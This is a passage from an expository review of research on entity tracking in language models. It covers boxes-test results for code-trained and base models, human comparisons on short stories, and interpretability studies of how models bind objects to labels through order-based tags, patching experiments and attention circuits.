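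These results suggest that both model size and the amount of code matter. Training the Llama 2 models on another 500 billion tokens of code helped the two larger models much more than the smallest. DeepSeek-Coder is about as small as the smallest Code Llama, but its developers used 2 trillion tokens. The two base models had almost the same score before the extra training, so the difference in code is a natural explanation for the difference in gains. However, this is only one comparison, and the two companies' models and data differ in other ways.

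### How much of the gain is tracking

A better score on non-trivial items doesn't always mean better tracking. The smaller base models had trouble even with boxes that no operation had touched, where they only had to copy the opening description. DeepSeek got 71.8% of these right and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 got 77.1%. The versions trained on extra code got 97.2% and 95.7%.

Something besides tracking evidently made the test difficult for these two models. They may have mixed up the boxes, for example, or lost their place while listing the contents of all seven. Training on code, which is full of lists and repeated patterns, could help with such problems, and this may also explain some of the large gains on non-trivial items.

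The largest pair avoids most of this problem. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters got 99.0% of the untouched boxes right and Code Llama got 99.4%, so neither had much trouble with the format. Code still helped on the other items, and it helped most when a box had gone through several operations:

| Operations on the box | Items | Llama 2, 70B | Code Llama, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,410 | 71.9% | 76.6% |
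| 2 | 1,083 | 43.7% | 54.2% |
| 3 | 651 | 31.2% | 47.3% |
| 4 | 288 | 21.9% | 41.0% |
| 5 | 142 | 25.4% | 36.6% |
| 6 | 106 | 25.5% | 43.4% |
| 7 | 29 | 27.6% | 37.9% |

The difference is less than 5 points after one operation and about 19 after four, roughly as expected if the extra training had improved the model's ability to combine successive changes. This pattern makes the pair stronger evidence for the view than DeepSeek's, although the average gain is only a third as large. The figures for seven operations come from 29 items and could easily be off by ten points or more.

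### Mathematics and alignment tuning

Kim and colleagues found little sign that further training on mathematics helps, as it should if any highly structured text were enough. DeepSeek-Math, which is DeepSeek-Coder trained further on data that included mathematics, got 41.5% of non-trivial items right, compared with 38.4% for DeepSeek-Coder. At 34 billion parameters, Llemma, a mathematical version of Code Llama, got 47.9%, compared with 45.5% for Code Llama. OpenMathMistral got 19.7%, compared with 28.0% for the Mistral model it came from.

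These comparisons cannot show that code is better than mathematics, because the mathematics training sets were much smaller than the code ones. Kim and colleagues point out that OpenMathMistral's training set was about a hundredth the size of Code Llama's code data. DeepSeek-Math's 120 billion tokens were more comparable, but it started from a model already trained on a lot of code, which may have had less left to gain. The study did not include a general model further trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of mathematics alone.

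The results for alignment tuning fit this view less well, because it helped all five base models. It raised the smallest Llama 2's score by 19 points, while extra code raised it by only 5, and it helped Gemma slightly more than code did. Kim and colleagues summarise the results as showing no consistent benefit across model families, but this is right only for the code models. DeepSeek-Coder's score fell from 38.4% to 33.7% after alignment tuning.

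The tuned version of the smallest Llama 2 was right on 35.5% of boxes with one operation and 24.4% of those with two, both about twice the baseline. From three operations on, it was close to the baseline. The tuned model could therefore follow changes to a limited extent, which the base model had not done when given the same two examples. Since alignment tuning mainly teaches models to follow instructions and give helpful answers, part of this ability was probably present before tuning.

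Formatting errors are unlikely to explain the whole difference. Kim and colleagues restricted all the models to answers in the right format, which raised the overall score of the largest Llama 2 from 54.95% to 62.13%. However, a model can follow the format and still misinterpret what belongs in it. Kim and colleagues also note that developers used different methods and data for alignment tuning, so its effects are hard to compare across model families.

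The table therefore supports a weaker version of the view. Code had the larger effect on DeepSeek and the two larger Llama 2 models, and the best result overall came from combining code with alignment tuning. In the smallest Llama 2 model and in Gemma, at least part of the apparent lack of ability was difficulty in showing it.

### Why code might help

Kim and Schuster's explanation is that programmers have to keep track of variables. Suppose a program sets a variable called `total` to 3, adds 2 to it, and later checks whether it equals 5. Predicting the 5 requires knowing the variable's current value, which the program never states before the check. Training on many such lines strongly favors models that represent what has changed. In prose, a writer may mention a key once and never say where it ended up, so the same ability would improve predictions less often.

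They offer this as speculation, and neither they nor Kim and colleagues test it. Programs rarely spell out the values of their variables, which is one reason for caution. After a line that deletes an item from a list, the next line usually doesn't state what is left. The deletion still makes some continuations less likely, such as deleting the same item again, but it is unclear how much accounting for this improves a model's predictions.

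The results fit the explanation reasonably well. It predicts that code helps most with long sequences of changes, as it did in the largest Llama 2 pair. But it does not obviously predict that code helps a model copy the contents of an untouched box, which was a large part of the improvement in the smaller models. Practice with variables may be only one of several ways that code helps.

Kim and Schuster also mention an earlier suggestion that code provides some *grounding*, a connection between symbols and what they stand for. This would partly answer Bender and Koller's argument about form, but the boxes test can't distinguish grounding from the simpler explanation that a model has only learned to follow variables, since either would produce the same score.

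Other tests give the view some support. Kim and colleagues cite work in which GPT-3.5 tracked objects better than GPT-3, and OpenAI's code model Codex did better than prose models on ProPara, a set of texts about processes. These results make it less likely that the advantage is limited to tasks about boxes. But they also rely on OpenAI's closed models, so it is again unclear what else had changed between GPT-3 and its successors.

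### More code or simply more training

The open pairs have their own confound, because the code models were trained for longer. Code Llama learned from 500 billion more tokens than Llama 2, and DeepSeek-Coder from 2 trillion more than DeepSeek. Testing whether the code mattered would require training another copy of each base model on as many additional tokens of prose. If that copy improved just as much, the benefit would come from longer training. The mathematical models are a poor substitute for this control, for the reasons given above.

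Extra prose probably does not explain the whole gain, since DeepSeek's score rose from well below the baseline to almost three times it, and the code models in all three families improved. But we cannot tell from the pairs alone how much of the gain is due to code, and Kim and colleagues say they plan controlled training experiments to address the remaining confounds.

Another limitation is that each pair compares a model trained on some code with one trained on more. Kim and colleagues note that developers now routinely include code in the training data of general-purpose models, and they give Llama 2 as an example. Without the extra code, the largest Llama 2 base model got 49.2% of non-trivial items right, more than three times the baseline. It also outperformed the smaller Code Llama models with 13 billion parameters (40.4%) and 34 billion parameters (45.5%).

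There is fairly good evidence that additional code helps, at least in models that are large enough or trained on enough of it. The evidence that prose alone is insufficient is weaker, because it comes mainly from GPT-3 and the T5 models, and GPT-3 differs from Llama 2 in much more than its share of code. Settling whether prose is enough requires models trained without any code, as discussed later.

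Training on code also uses next-token prediction, so none of this counts against that objective. Two base models, code-davinci-002 and the largest Llama 2, beat the random baseline on non-trivial items without any tuning on human feedback. If doing well on the boxes test counts as entity tracking, these results show that next-token prediction can produce it.

The boxes test may also favour models that know code. Drożdż and Heilbron compare such items to "executing a program" and argue that the need for large, code-trained models may reflect the task's own demands. The numbered containers and terse commands look more like a program than a story. If Drożdż and Heilbron are right, training on code could raise the score partly by making this kind of text more familiar. AltForms doesn't rule this out, because it changes the words but keeps the labelled containers and the list of commands.

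### Scores from newer models

Kim and Schuster added results for GPT-4 to their paper in 2023. It did considerably better than GPT-3.5 on the basic test, on MoveContents and on AmbiRef, though its accuracy still fell as the number of operations increased. OpenAI had published nothing about GPT-4's training data, so Kim and Schuster drew no conclusion about the cause of the improvement.

The most recent scores come from a 2026 paper by Tang and colleagues. Its strongest model was Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, a general-purpose base model from 2024. With two examples and answers for all boxes, it was right on 74.3% of boxes after three operations. The best model in the 2024 study, a Code Llama of the same size with alignment tuning, had scored 51.9%, and it also scored lower at every other number of operations. A later general model thus seems to have outperformed the best specialised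 code model of the previous generation.

The comparison is only approximate. Tang and colleagues reworded the test and put fewer objects in the boxes at the start, which should make it easier. Yet Code Llama with 13 billion parameters scored 20.4% after one operation on their version, compared with 60.8% on the original. Some of the gap may exist because Kim and colleagues restricted the format of the model's answers and Tang and colleagues did not. The new wording may also have contributed. If the wording did, part of what code training gave this model depended on how the boxes were described.

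There appear to be no published boxes-test scores for models released in 2025 or 2026, but other tests give a rough idea of what has changed since GPT-3.5. In one task from *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025), three people in a line repeatedly swap places, and the model has to say whether one of them is now to the left or right of another. GPT-4 and Llama 3 could track the changes, especially when they wrote out intermediate steps, while earlier models often failed after a certain number of swaps.

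*Grid-Bench* (2026) is much harder than the boxes test, which has at most 12 operations. Models have to predict the exact state of a small grid world after 8, 16, 32 or 64 steps. GPT-5.6 Sol got 314 of 768 items right (41%) and Claude 5 Sonnet got 201 (26%). The other four models all scored below 8%, and none of them solved more than one of the 64-step items. A wrong answer doesn't imply that a model would fail to track seven boxes, because it may have misapplied a rule of the grid world or got a single cell wrong.

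## The view that ordinary pre-training is enough, even in small models

The boxes test reads more like a program than a story, so a small model might fail it and still follow ordinary prose. Drożdż and Heilbron tested this in August 2026 with short stories about someone tidying a room. They found that a base model with 410 million parameters located objects about as accurately as people did. They concluded that entity tracking emerges in much smaller models than earlier work had suggested.

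They compare this result with those of two of the code models that Kim and colleagues tested, Code Llama with 13 billion parameters and DeepSeek-Coder with 7 billion. The 410-million-parameter model has about a thirtieth of Code Llama's parameters and a seventeenth of DeepSeek-Coder's. It belongs to Pythia, a family of open models each trained on about 300 billion tokens, mostly ordinary language.

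### Stories about tidying a room

In each story, a character moves objects such as a key, a scarf or a photo between containers such as a bag, a drawer and a basket. The stories have five levels of complexity:

| Level | Objects | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | The character puts an object in a container. |
| 2 | 1 | The character then moves it to a second container. |
| 3 | 2 | Two objects share a container, and the character moves each to a different place. |
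| 4 | 3 | After putting one object away, the character moves a second to a container that turns out to hold a third, then moves the third. |
| 5 | 4 | As at level 4, but the third object goes into a container that holds a fourth, which the character then moves. |

A filler sentence, in which the character checks a phone or looks out of the window, separates the last move from the query.

The more complex stories here mostly have more objects. No object goes into more than two containers, whereas a single box in the boxes test can go through seven operations. The questions are also about where an object is, not what a container holds, so a reader never has to combine several additions and removals into one answer. This difference affects whether a model could pass by using a shortcut (discussed in a later section).

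Drożdż and Heilbron use two formats. In the *explicit* format, the model has to name an object's location. In one level-3 story, Sophia puts a key into a blue basket and notices a photo there. She moves the key to a box and the photo to a bag, then glances out of the window. The query is "The key is in the ...", and the right answer is "box". They prompt the model to reply with a single word.

In the *implicit* format, there is no question. The story continues in one of two ways, and the model passes if it gives the right continuation a higher probability:

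log p(right continuation | story) > log p(wrong continuation | story).

For example, Emma puts a wallet into a bag and then moves it to a box. In the right continuation, she later "picked up the wallet from the box and placed it into the bag". In the wrong one, she "picked up the wallet from the bag and placed it into the basket". The two continuations are identical up to the first container, so those shared words don't affect the comparison. The result depends mainly on whether the model gives "box" or "bag" a higher probability after "from the", though the second container also affects it.

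The implicit format suits base models because it uses the same probabilities that pre-training adjusts. The explicit format also requires a model to understand a question and follow an instruction. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) studied other tasks and found that such extra demands hurt small models most.

### How accurate people were

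Drożdż and Heilbron recruited 48 people, who averaged 75.3% and 79.3% correct in the two formats. Their accuracy fell as the stories became more complex, but it did not depend on how recently the relevant event had happened, and length alone did not make a story harder. People therefore seem to have been limited by how many things they had to keep apart, not by how long they had to remember them.

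These averages are low for stories of a few sentences, partly because people had to read and answer under time pressure. In the implicit format, they also overstate how often people knew the answer, because guessing gives 50%. Someone who knows half of the answers and guesses the rest will score 75% on average, and someone who knows 60% will score 80%. A model at "human level" in this format may therefore be guessing where the object is in four or five stories out of ten.

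The averages also leave out the weakest participants, because Drożdż and Heilbron excluded people who scored below 50%. Their plots of individual accuracy cover 41 people in the explicit format and 43 in the implicit one. If everyone missing had scored 40%, including them would lower the averages by roughly four to six points. Excluding them is reasonable in the implicit format, where a score below 50% suggests that someone was guessing or not paying attention. But the explicit format has more than two possible answers, so someone who scored below 50% may have been trying and found the task hard.

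Either way, the exclusions make the human level harder to reach, so they can't explain why such a small model reached it.

### How accuracy grew with size and training

In the implicit format, Pythia's accuracy rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters, barely better than guessing, to 89.6% at 12 billion. Drożdż and Heilbron report that it first matches people at 410 million. These are all base models, trained only to predict the next token. If the stories do require entity tracking, the result is strong evidence that next-token prediction can produce it.

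The amount of training text seems to matter about as much as size. The smallest OLMo 2 model has about 1 billion parameters and scored 88.5%, almost the same as the largest Pythia model with twelve times as many. But it learned from about 4 trillion tokens, some thirteen times as many as Pythia. Multiplying parameters by tokens gives a rough measure of the computation that went into training:

- OLMo 2, 1B: 1 billion × 4 trillion = 4.0 × 10²¹
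- Pythia, 12B: 12 billion × 0.3 trillion = 3.6 × 10²¹

The two products are close, and so are the scores. This is only one pair of models, trained on different data, so the match may be partly luck. Still, it suggests that 410 million parameters is not a fixed threshold. The number of parameters needed to reach human level might fall as the amount of training text grows.

OLMo 2's 32-billion-parameter model did not follow the general pattern of improvement with size. Drożdż and Heilbron suggest that differences in its training may be responsible. Ai2's announcement of the model, *OLMo 2 32B* (2025), describes several. Ai2 rewrote its training software for this model and switched to a new version of PyTorch, the underlying software library, partway through training. The switch slightly changed how the software calculated one of the quantities that training minimizes. Ai2 acknowledged that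 switching versions during a run risks unexpected side effects, but accepted the risk because the new version made training about 20% faster.

None of this shows that the software caused the odd result, and the instruction-tuned version of the same model did best of its family in the explicit format. The OLMo 2 models are also worse than Pythia for isolating the effect of size, because Ai2 trained the larger ones on more text, up to 4 trillion tokens at 7 billion parameters, 5 trillion at 13 billion and 6 trillion at 32 billion. With only one training run per size, one odd result is hard to interpret.

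Drożdż and Heilbron included Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 only as reference points. Both models scored nearly perfectly at every level, so the stories are too easy to show where models of around 70 billion parameters begin to fail.

### Nonsense words and impossible objects

A model could do well on stories about everyday objects by relying on where such things are usually found. Drożdż and Heilbron therefore wrote two more versions of the stories. One replaces the objects' names with made-up words, so that a key becomes a "kel" and a wallet a "gallel". The other uses things that are unlikely or impossible to find in a drawer, such as a squid, a volcano or justice.

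The models' accuracy at picking the right place stayed within 3 percentage points of their accuracy on the standard version, in every model family and in both formats. This would mean little if the changes had hardly affected the models' predictions, but Drożdż and Heilbron found that they clearly had. The models gave the versions with made-up words probabilities 10¹⁷ to 10²⁷ times lower than the originals, and those with improbable objects probabilities 10⁸ to 10¹⁶ times lower. The ratios are so large because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens.

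This is good evidence that the scores don't depend on where keys and wallets usually go. A kel has no usual place, so the model has to use the story. But the containers were still ordinary and the order of events did not change, so a rule based on where words appear in the story would work just as well for a kel as for a key.

### Human level depends on the format

Instruction tuning greatly improved OLMo 2's one-word answers, but even the tuned models had to be fairly large to do well in the explicit format. Their accuracy rose from 55% at 1 billion parameters to 94% at 32 billion, and the smaller models got much worse as the stories became more complex. The 1-billion-parameter model scored well below the human average in this format, though it is more than twice the size of the Pythia model that matched people in the other format.

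The claim about 410 million parameters therefore applies to the implicit format. There are good reasons to prefer that format for testing what a small base model has learned. But the explicit format is more informative about whether someone could ask the model where the key is and rely on the answer, and the smallest OLMo 2 model falls short in that format.

### A hurried reader and a model that can look back

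Drożdż and Heilbron wanted to measure the tracking that readers do as they go along, without deliberate effort, so they had people answer quickly. They argue that the boxes test measures something else, because a person would have to work through it step by step and would struggle without extra time or pen and paper.

Kim and Schuster had anticipated a similar objection, that their test requires more short-term memory than most people have. They accept that nobody could be expected to keep the contents of seven boxes in mind. But a transformer can use any earlier word in its input, so they argue that a fair comparison would let people re-read the text after seeing the query. They didn't run such a study, but report that they had no trouble doing the task themselves when they could see the description.

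This standard would probably change the result for the stories. A person with the text in front of them and no time limit should find the key nearly every time, even among four objects. The best models could then match people but hardly exceed them, and a 410-million-parameter model would be far behind. The claim in the paper's title, "Exceeds human performance", is therefore true of people in a hurry, but it doesn't show that models are better at working out where things are.

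Unlimited re-reading is not a perfectly fair comparison either, because it gives people more opportunity to reason than the model has. A person with enough time can work through the story one move at a time and write down each result. A model that has to answer at once cannot write anything down, and its fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence. A timed reader, though, has worse access to the text than the model, so keeping the story on the screen and allowing only a few seconds for the answer would be closer to the model's situation. Drożdż and Heilbron instead propose extending the comparison by letting both people and models reason for longer.

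A timed test is a reasonable way to find out whether small models can follow a story as well as someone reading at normal speed, but it is less useful for finding out whether they do so in the same way. Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, argue more generally that mainstream models are becoming less helpful for studying how people process language. Two readers could both score 79% while failing on entirely different stories, but Drożdż and Heilbron compare only how often people and models are wrong, not which mistakes they make, a limitation they acknowledge.

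Researchers could make the comparison closer by limiting the model's memory instead of helping the people. In a post about separate work, Heilbron (2026) reports that giving language models a human-like fading memory improved their language learning but unexpectedly made them worse at predicting human reading times. Testing such a model on the stories would show whether it still reaches human level when it cannot use every earlier word equally well.

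### The nearest independent evidence

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a reply to Drożdż and Heilbron or a replication of their study. The closest independent evidence comes from *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026). They tested Pythia and OLMo 2 models at many points during training, mainly to see whether the models can follow what characters in a story believe.

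The 192 stories come from a test that Trott and colleagues published in 2023. In one, David stores some wine in the garage, and Marta later moves it to the fridge, either while David is watching or while he is out. The order in which the two places are mentioned varies across the stories, so a model that always picks the last one mentioned would be right only half the time. Rivière and colleagues added questions about where the object was at the start and at the end, and who had put it in each place.

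The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model learned to report both locations during pre-training. This supports Drożdż and Heilbron's view that ordinary pre-training can teach a model where things are, using different stories from theirs and better control over word order. The model learned to answer the location questions before it learned to follow beliefs, as expected if following beliefs depends on knowing the facts.

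The same model had trouble tracking who had done what. It correctly said that Marta had moved the wine to the fridge, but it also tended to say that she had put it in the garage. Since it favoured Marta's name in both cases, its correct answer to the first question is weak evidence that it had followed her actions. Rivière and colleagues got the same result when they reworded the two questions to be as similar as possible.

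The model also made a mistake about Marta's beliefs. She had moved the wine herself, so she must have known where it was. Yet when the story continued with what Marta "thinks", the model favoured the garage. It was more likely to do so when David had missed the move, although David's knowledge has no bearing on Marta's. The results suggest that a model can identify an object's location well without having a consistent representation of the whole scene.

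The study provides less evidence about small models, because it focused on the questions about location and about who moved the object only for the 13-billion-parameter model. The other models' results on beliefs offer a rough check, because when David has watched the move, he goes to where the wine now is. On these items, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model was right 78.1% of the time, the largest Pythia model 68.1% and the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model 57.7%. These are averages over all of pre-training, including early stages when the models had learned little, so the finished models may do better. The results are compatible with some tracking in a small Pythia model, but they don't confirm that it reaches human level.

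### Both model families learned from code

The main limitation of Drożdż and Heilbron's study is that neither family of models was trained on prose alone. Pythia was trained on the Pile, which includes code, and Ai2 lists Starcoder, a large collection of code, among the sources for OLMo 2. Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge that they therefore cannot isolate what code contributed. Their results show that a model can do well on the stories without specialised code training, but they don't show that training on prose alone is enough.

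The results still challenge Kim and Schuster's conclusion, which was about models trained *mainly* on prose, as Pythia was. If placing objects in these stories counts as entity tracking, some such models can do it without fine-tuning. Drożdż and Heilbron did not compare models trained on different amounts of code, so their findings are compatible with Kim and Schuster's other conclusion, that adding code improves tracking considerably.

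It is harder to say how far the new study lowers the requirements found in earlier work, because it used a different test and none of the models from the boxes studies. The closest comparison is between two related Llama models with 70 billion parameters. Llama 3.3 made almost no mistakes on the stories, while Llama 3.1, with the best of four prompts, was right on 74.3% of boxes after three operations. This suggests that the stories are much easier, which alone could explain much of the difference in the model size required.

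Giving the stories to Llama 2 and Code Llama would directly test whether training on code mainly helps with the program-like form of the boxes test, as Drożdż and Heilbron suspect. If they are right, the extra training on code should help much less on the stories than it did on the boxes. If it improves tracking in general, Code Llama should also do better on the stories, at least on those that Llama 2 doesn't already handle well.

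## How a model finds the entity a query refers to

Before a model can keep up with an object that moves, it has to be able to find one that stays put. Suppose it reads

The key is in Box F, the coin is in Box Q, the map is in Box X, the ring is in Box T. Box Q contains the

The next word should be "coin". Any of the four objects would fit the grammar, so the model has to match objects to boxes. This matching is called binding, and researchers have studied it mostly with texts like this one, in which nothing changes.

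Each object comes before its box, as in Tang and colleagues' version of the boxes test, so the model can't just copy from a phrase that matches the query. Because of this order, the activations at "Q" can include information about the coin, but those at "coin" can't include any about Box Q, which comes four words later.

### Activation patching

Most of the evidence comes from *activation patching*, an intervention in which researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another. Li and colleagues' experiment with two drained beakers was an early example. To see how it works, take a second text with the same objects and boxes in different pairs:

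The map is in Box T, the key is in Box X, the ring is in Box F, the coin is in Box Q. Box F contains the

The right answer here is "ring". A researcher runs the model on this text and saves its activations at the last word, "the". The researcher then runs the model on the first text, replaces the activations at its last word with the saved ones in a chosen layer, and lets the remaining layers finish as usual. The model's answer indicates what the copied activations contained:

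| Answer to the first text | What the copied activations contained |
|---|---|
| coin | nothing that affects the answer |
| ring | the second text's answer, or a pointer to it |
| key | the label F, since Box F holds the key in the first text |
| map | the number three, since Box F comes third in the second text and the map comes third in the first |

The answer "map" would be the most surprising, because it is wrong for both texts. It would be hard to explain unless the model finds objects by their place in the order.

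### Tags that link a box to its object

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) tested a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model on pairs of people and countries. In one example, Alice's home is in the French capital and Bob's is in the Thai one, and the question is which city Bob lives in. The text names only the countries, not the cities. The model has to connect Bob with Thailand before it can answer "Bangkok".

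They propose that the model gives both members of a pair the same abstract tag, a *binding identifier*, and answers a query about Bob by finding the country with Bob's tag. In the boxes text, "coin" and "Q" would share one tag, and "map" and "X" another.

Feng and Steinhardt also propose that the model simply adds the tag to its representation of the word:

activation at "coin" = f(coin) + b(2)

activation at "Q" = g(Q) + c(2)

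Here f(coin) and g(Q) represent the words, while the tag vectors b(2) and c(2) mark them as members of the second pair. The two tag vectors correspond to each other but need not be identical.

If this is right, researchers should be able to change who is linked to what without changing any words. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between two tags by subtracting the activations at first-mentioned countries from those at second-mentioned ones. They averaged the result over 500 samples, so that the differences between particular countries cancelled out. They did the same for people. By adding and subtracting these differences, they could swap the tags of the two countries, the two people, or both. The table shows how often the model's answer still agreed with the text:

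| Tags swapped | Query about the first person | Query about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| People | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Guessing between the two countries would give 50%, so a score near zero means that the model consistently chose the other person's country. Swapping both sets of tags restored the right answers because each person's tag again matched the right country's. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, with accuracy staying at 97% or higher. These results are strong evidence that the model uses the tags, at least for two pairs. (The scores include a correction for the model's general preference for countries mentioned later.)

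The tags also carry over between kinds of text. Feng and Steinhardt erased the tags in a capitals task with three pairs and replaced them with tags estimated from other tasks. Tags from texts about people's favourite foods gave 80% accuracy, against 88% for the task's own tags and 33% for guessing. Tags from texts that listed all the people before all the countries gave 87%. No clause in those texts contains just one pair, so the tags must do more than mark words that occur close together.

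Feng and Steinhardt found binding identifiers in every sufficiently large model they tested from the Pythia and LLaMA families, and the interventions worked better in larger models. In a multiple-choice task, however, they found that an instruction-tuned model used a different method, storing each option's text and letter together instead of giving them a common tag.

### The tags encode order

The swaps show that tags exist but not how they differ. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that they differ mainly by order of mention. They gave the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 1,000 texts, each with seven boxes and seven objects, and collected the activations at the box label in the query. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. In the middle layers, most clearly layer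 8, the boxes lined up along one direction in the order the text mentioned them.

Dai and colleagues then shifted the activations along this direction. One text listed coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat, each in its own box, and the query asked about the first box. A shift of one step changed the answer from "coffee" to "stone", and two steps gave "map". Three steps gave "map" again instead of "coat", and further steps gave "string", "watch" and "meat". The model seems to represent order on a continuous scale, with a range of values for each position, so steps of equal size don't always reach the next range. In the text about Box F and its neighbours, a shift of one step from Box F should change the answer to the coin.

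When Dai and colleagues put filler such as "I will find out that" at the start, every box came later in the text but kept its place in the order. The values along the direction depended strongly on the order and hardly at all on the length of the filler. This also helps explain why Feng and Steinhardt could change the apparent positions of names and countries inside the model with almost no effect on its answers, a result that might otherwise seem to conflict with that of Dai and colleagues. If the activations already include a tag for "second", moving them should make little difference.

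However, the order direction was almost as clear in texts that only said the objects were scattered around, without linking them to boxes, so it doesn't itself record which object is in which box. The model apparently numbers things as they come up and can then use the numbers for binding. Dai and colleagues examined only the query, so their experiments don't show how the numbers get there.

When a text gives several facts about each entity, a single number is not enough to find the right one. If Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin, a model needs both the person and the relation to find Berlin. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) studied such texts with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. It found that the activations at words like "Berlin" form a rough grid, with the order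 of the entities along one direction and the order of the relations along the other. Berlin would be in the cell for the second person and the second relation. Disturbing the activations along these directions sharply reduced accuracy, while doing so along random directions had little or no effect.

### Four steps in Llama-7B

Each attention step in a transformer consists of several *attention heads* that work in parallel, each weighting earlier words in its own way. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) looked for the heads in the original Llama-7B that move the number from the earlier sentence to the end of the query. Their texts described seven boxes and used the same wording as the example above.

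They used *path patching*, which changes only what one part of the model passes to another. If replacing a head's contribution with one from a randomised text makes the right answer less likely, that head matters. Working backwards from the answer, they identified a circuit of 72 heads in four groups. On the example, the circuit would work as follows:

1. At the first "Q", five *structure reader* heads collect information from the phrase "the coin is in Box Q".
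2. At the "Q" in the query, 20 *position detector* heads attend to the first "Q" and bring that information forward.
3. At the final "the", seven *position transmitter* heads attend to the "Q" in the query and pass on the coin's place in the order.
4. Also at the final "the", 40 *value fetcher* heads use this place to attend to the word "coin" and make it the prediction.

The model therefore gets the answer from the word "coin" itself and uses the box label only to find it.

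To work out what each group of heads passes on, Prakash and colleagues patched the heads using separate pairs of texts for the object, the label and the position. The position detectors and transmitters mainly carried position (the answer "map" in the table of possible patching results), and the value fetchers carried the object ("ring"). The role of the structure readers is less certain because none of the three tests showed what they carry, so the researchers named them after the words they attend to.

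The circuit alone is enough to reach the model's full accuracy. When Prakash and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, accuracy stayed at 66%. Random sets of the same number of heads scored 0%, and picking one of the seven objects at random would score 14%.

A score of 66% is low for a task in which nothing moves. The same model got nearly all untouched boxes right in Kim and colleagues' study, but there it had two worked examples and could copy from a matching phrase. Much of its success on those boxes may have come from copying.

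Prakash and colleagues then tested three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B, using the same 72 heads:

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Whole model | Only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | nothing | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic | 82% | 72% |

After fine-tuning, the original heads still accounted for most of the models' performance on the task. When Prakash and colleagues searched the two arithmetic models separately, they found larger circuits of 175 heads each. They describe these circuits as roughly containing the original one, though by their counts each includes only 54 of its 72 heads in the same roles.

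To find where the improvement came from, they copied activations from the arithmetic models into Llama-7B while both processed the same text. Copying the output of the value fetchers alone raised Llama-7B to the arithmetic models' accuracy. They concluded that fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism instead of creating a new one.

Another of their results suggests that Llama-7B could already bind better than its score indicated. When they kept only the heads from Goat's circuit active in Llama-7B, its accuracy rose from 66% to 77% without further training. Prakash and colleagues suspect that some of the other heads had been pushing it toward wrong answers. The result is evidence that a base model can have unused ability, though only for binding.

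The circuit is not unique to Llama-7B. Tang and colleagues found the same four-part arrangement in CodeLlama-13B and Gemma-2-2B.

### Pointers and addresses

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, describe a more general pattern, which they call a *lookback*. The model makes two copies of some identifying information, such as "second in the order". One copy, the *address*, sits at an earlier word next to information that may be needed later, the *payload*. The other copy, the *pointer*, goes to the place where the model needs the payload. Attention then connects the two. Leaving out some details, the weight that a head gives to earlier word j is proportional to

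exp(p · aⱼ),

where the model computes p from the pointer and aⱼ from the address at word j. The weight is largest where pointer and address match best.

In the boxes example, one lookback would lead from the label Q to the number two, and another from the number two to the word "coin". Prakash and colleagues call these the *binding lookback* and the *answer lookback*.

Prakash and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. The model is asked what a character believes a container holds. In one pair of stories, the answer to the original is "coffee", the second drink mentioned, and the answer to the other is "tea", the first drink mentioned. The researchers copied the activations at the last token from the other story into the original, one layer at a time.

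From about layer 56 on, the model output "tea", so by then the activations contained the retrieved word. Between layers 34 and 52 it output "beer", which was the first drink in the original story but not the right answer to either question. Those activations must have contained a pointer to the first drink rather than the word itself. The model therefore seems to retrieve the word between layers 52 and 56. If Llama-3-70B-Instruct handles boxes the same way, patching between the two box texts should give "map" in the middle layers and "ring" in the later ones.

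Each experiment used 80 samples that the model answered correctly, so the results explain how it succeeds on short stories with two characters, but not what goes wrong when it fails.

Prakash and colleagues also suggest why training might produce lookbacks. A model processes each word of a story without access to the words that follow, and computing the answer to every possible question in advance would be wasteful. Storing information so that the model can retrieve it at later words is more useful. They offer this as an intuition and didn't test it.

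### Why order fails in the middle of a long list

The experiments on order used at most seven pairs. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used lists of 20. They tested nine instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested two of the models on all ten of their binding tasks and the others on two tasks.

They patched the last token using pairs of texts like the two box examples, in which order, label and answer each lead to a different object. In Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, order almost completely determined the answer when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the remaining answers were objects close to the indicated place, as if the model had only an approximate position to use.

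Patching makes the clues contradict each other, whereas in normal text they all lead to the same object, so this result doesn't mean that the model gets 80% of ordinary questions about the middle of a list wrong. But imprecise information about order could not reliably pick out one object from its neighbours, so the model needs other clues.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues identified two mechanisms. In the *lexical mechanism*, the model uses the queried word to look for the object bound to it. Patching this lexical information between the box texts gives "key", the object in Box F. In the *reflexive mechanism*, the model uses a pointer to the answer, which gives "ring".

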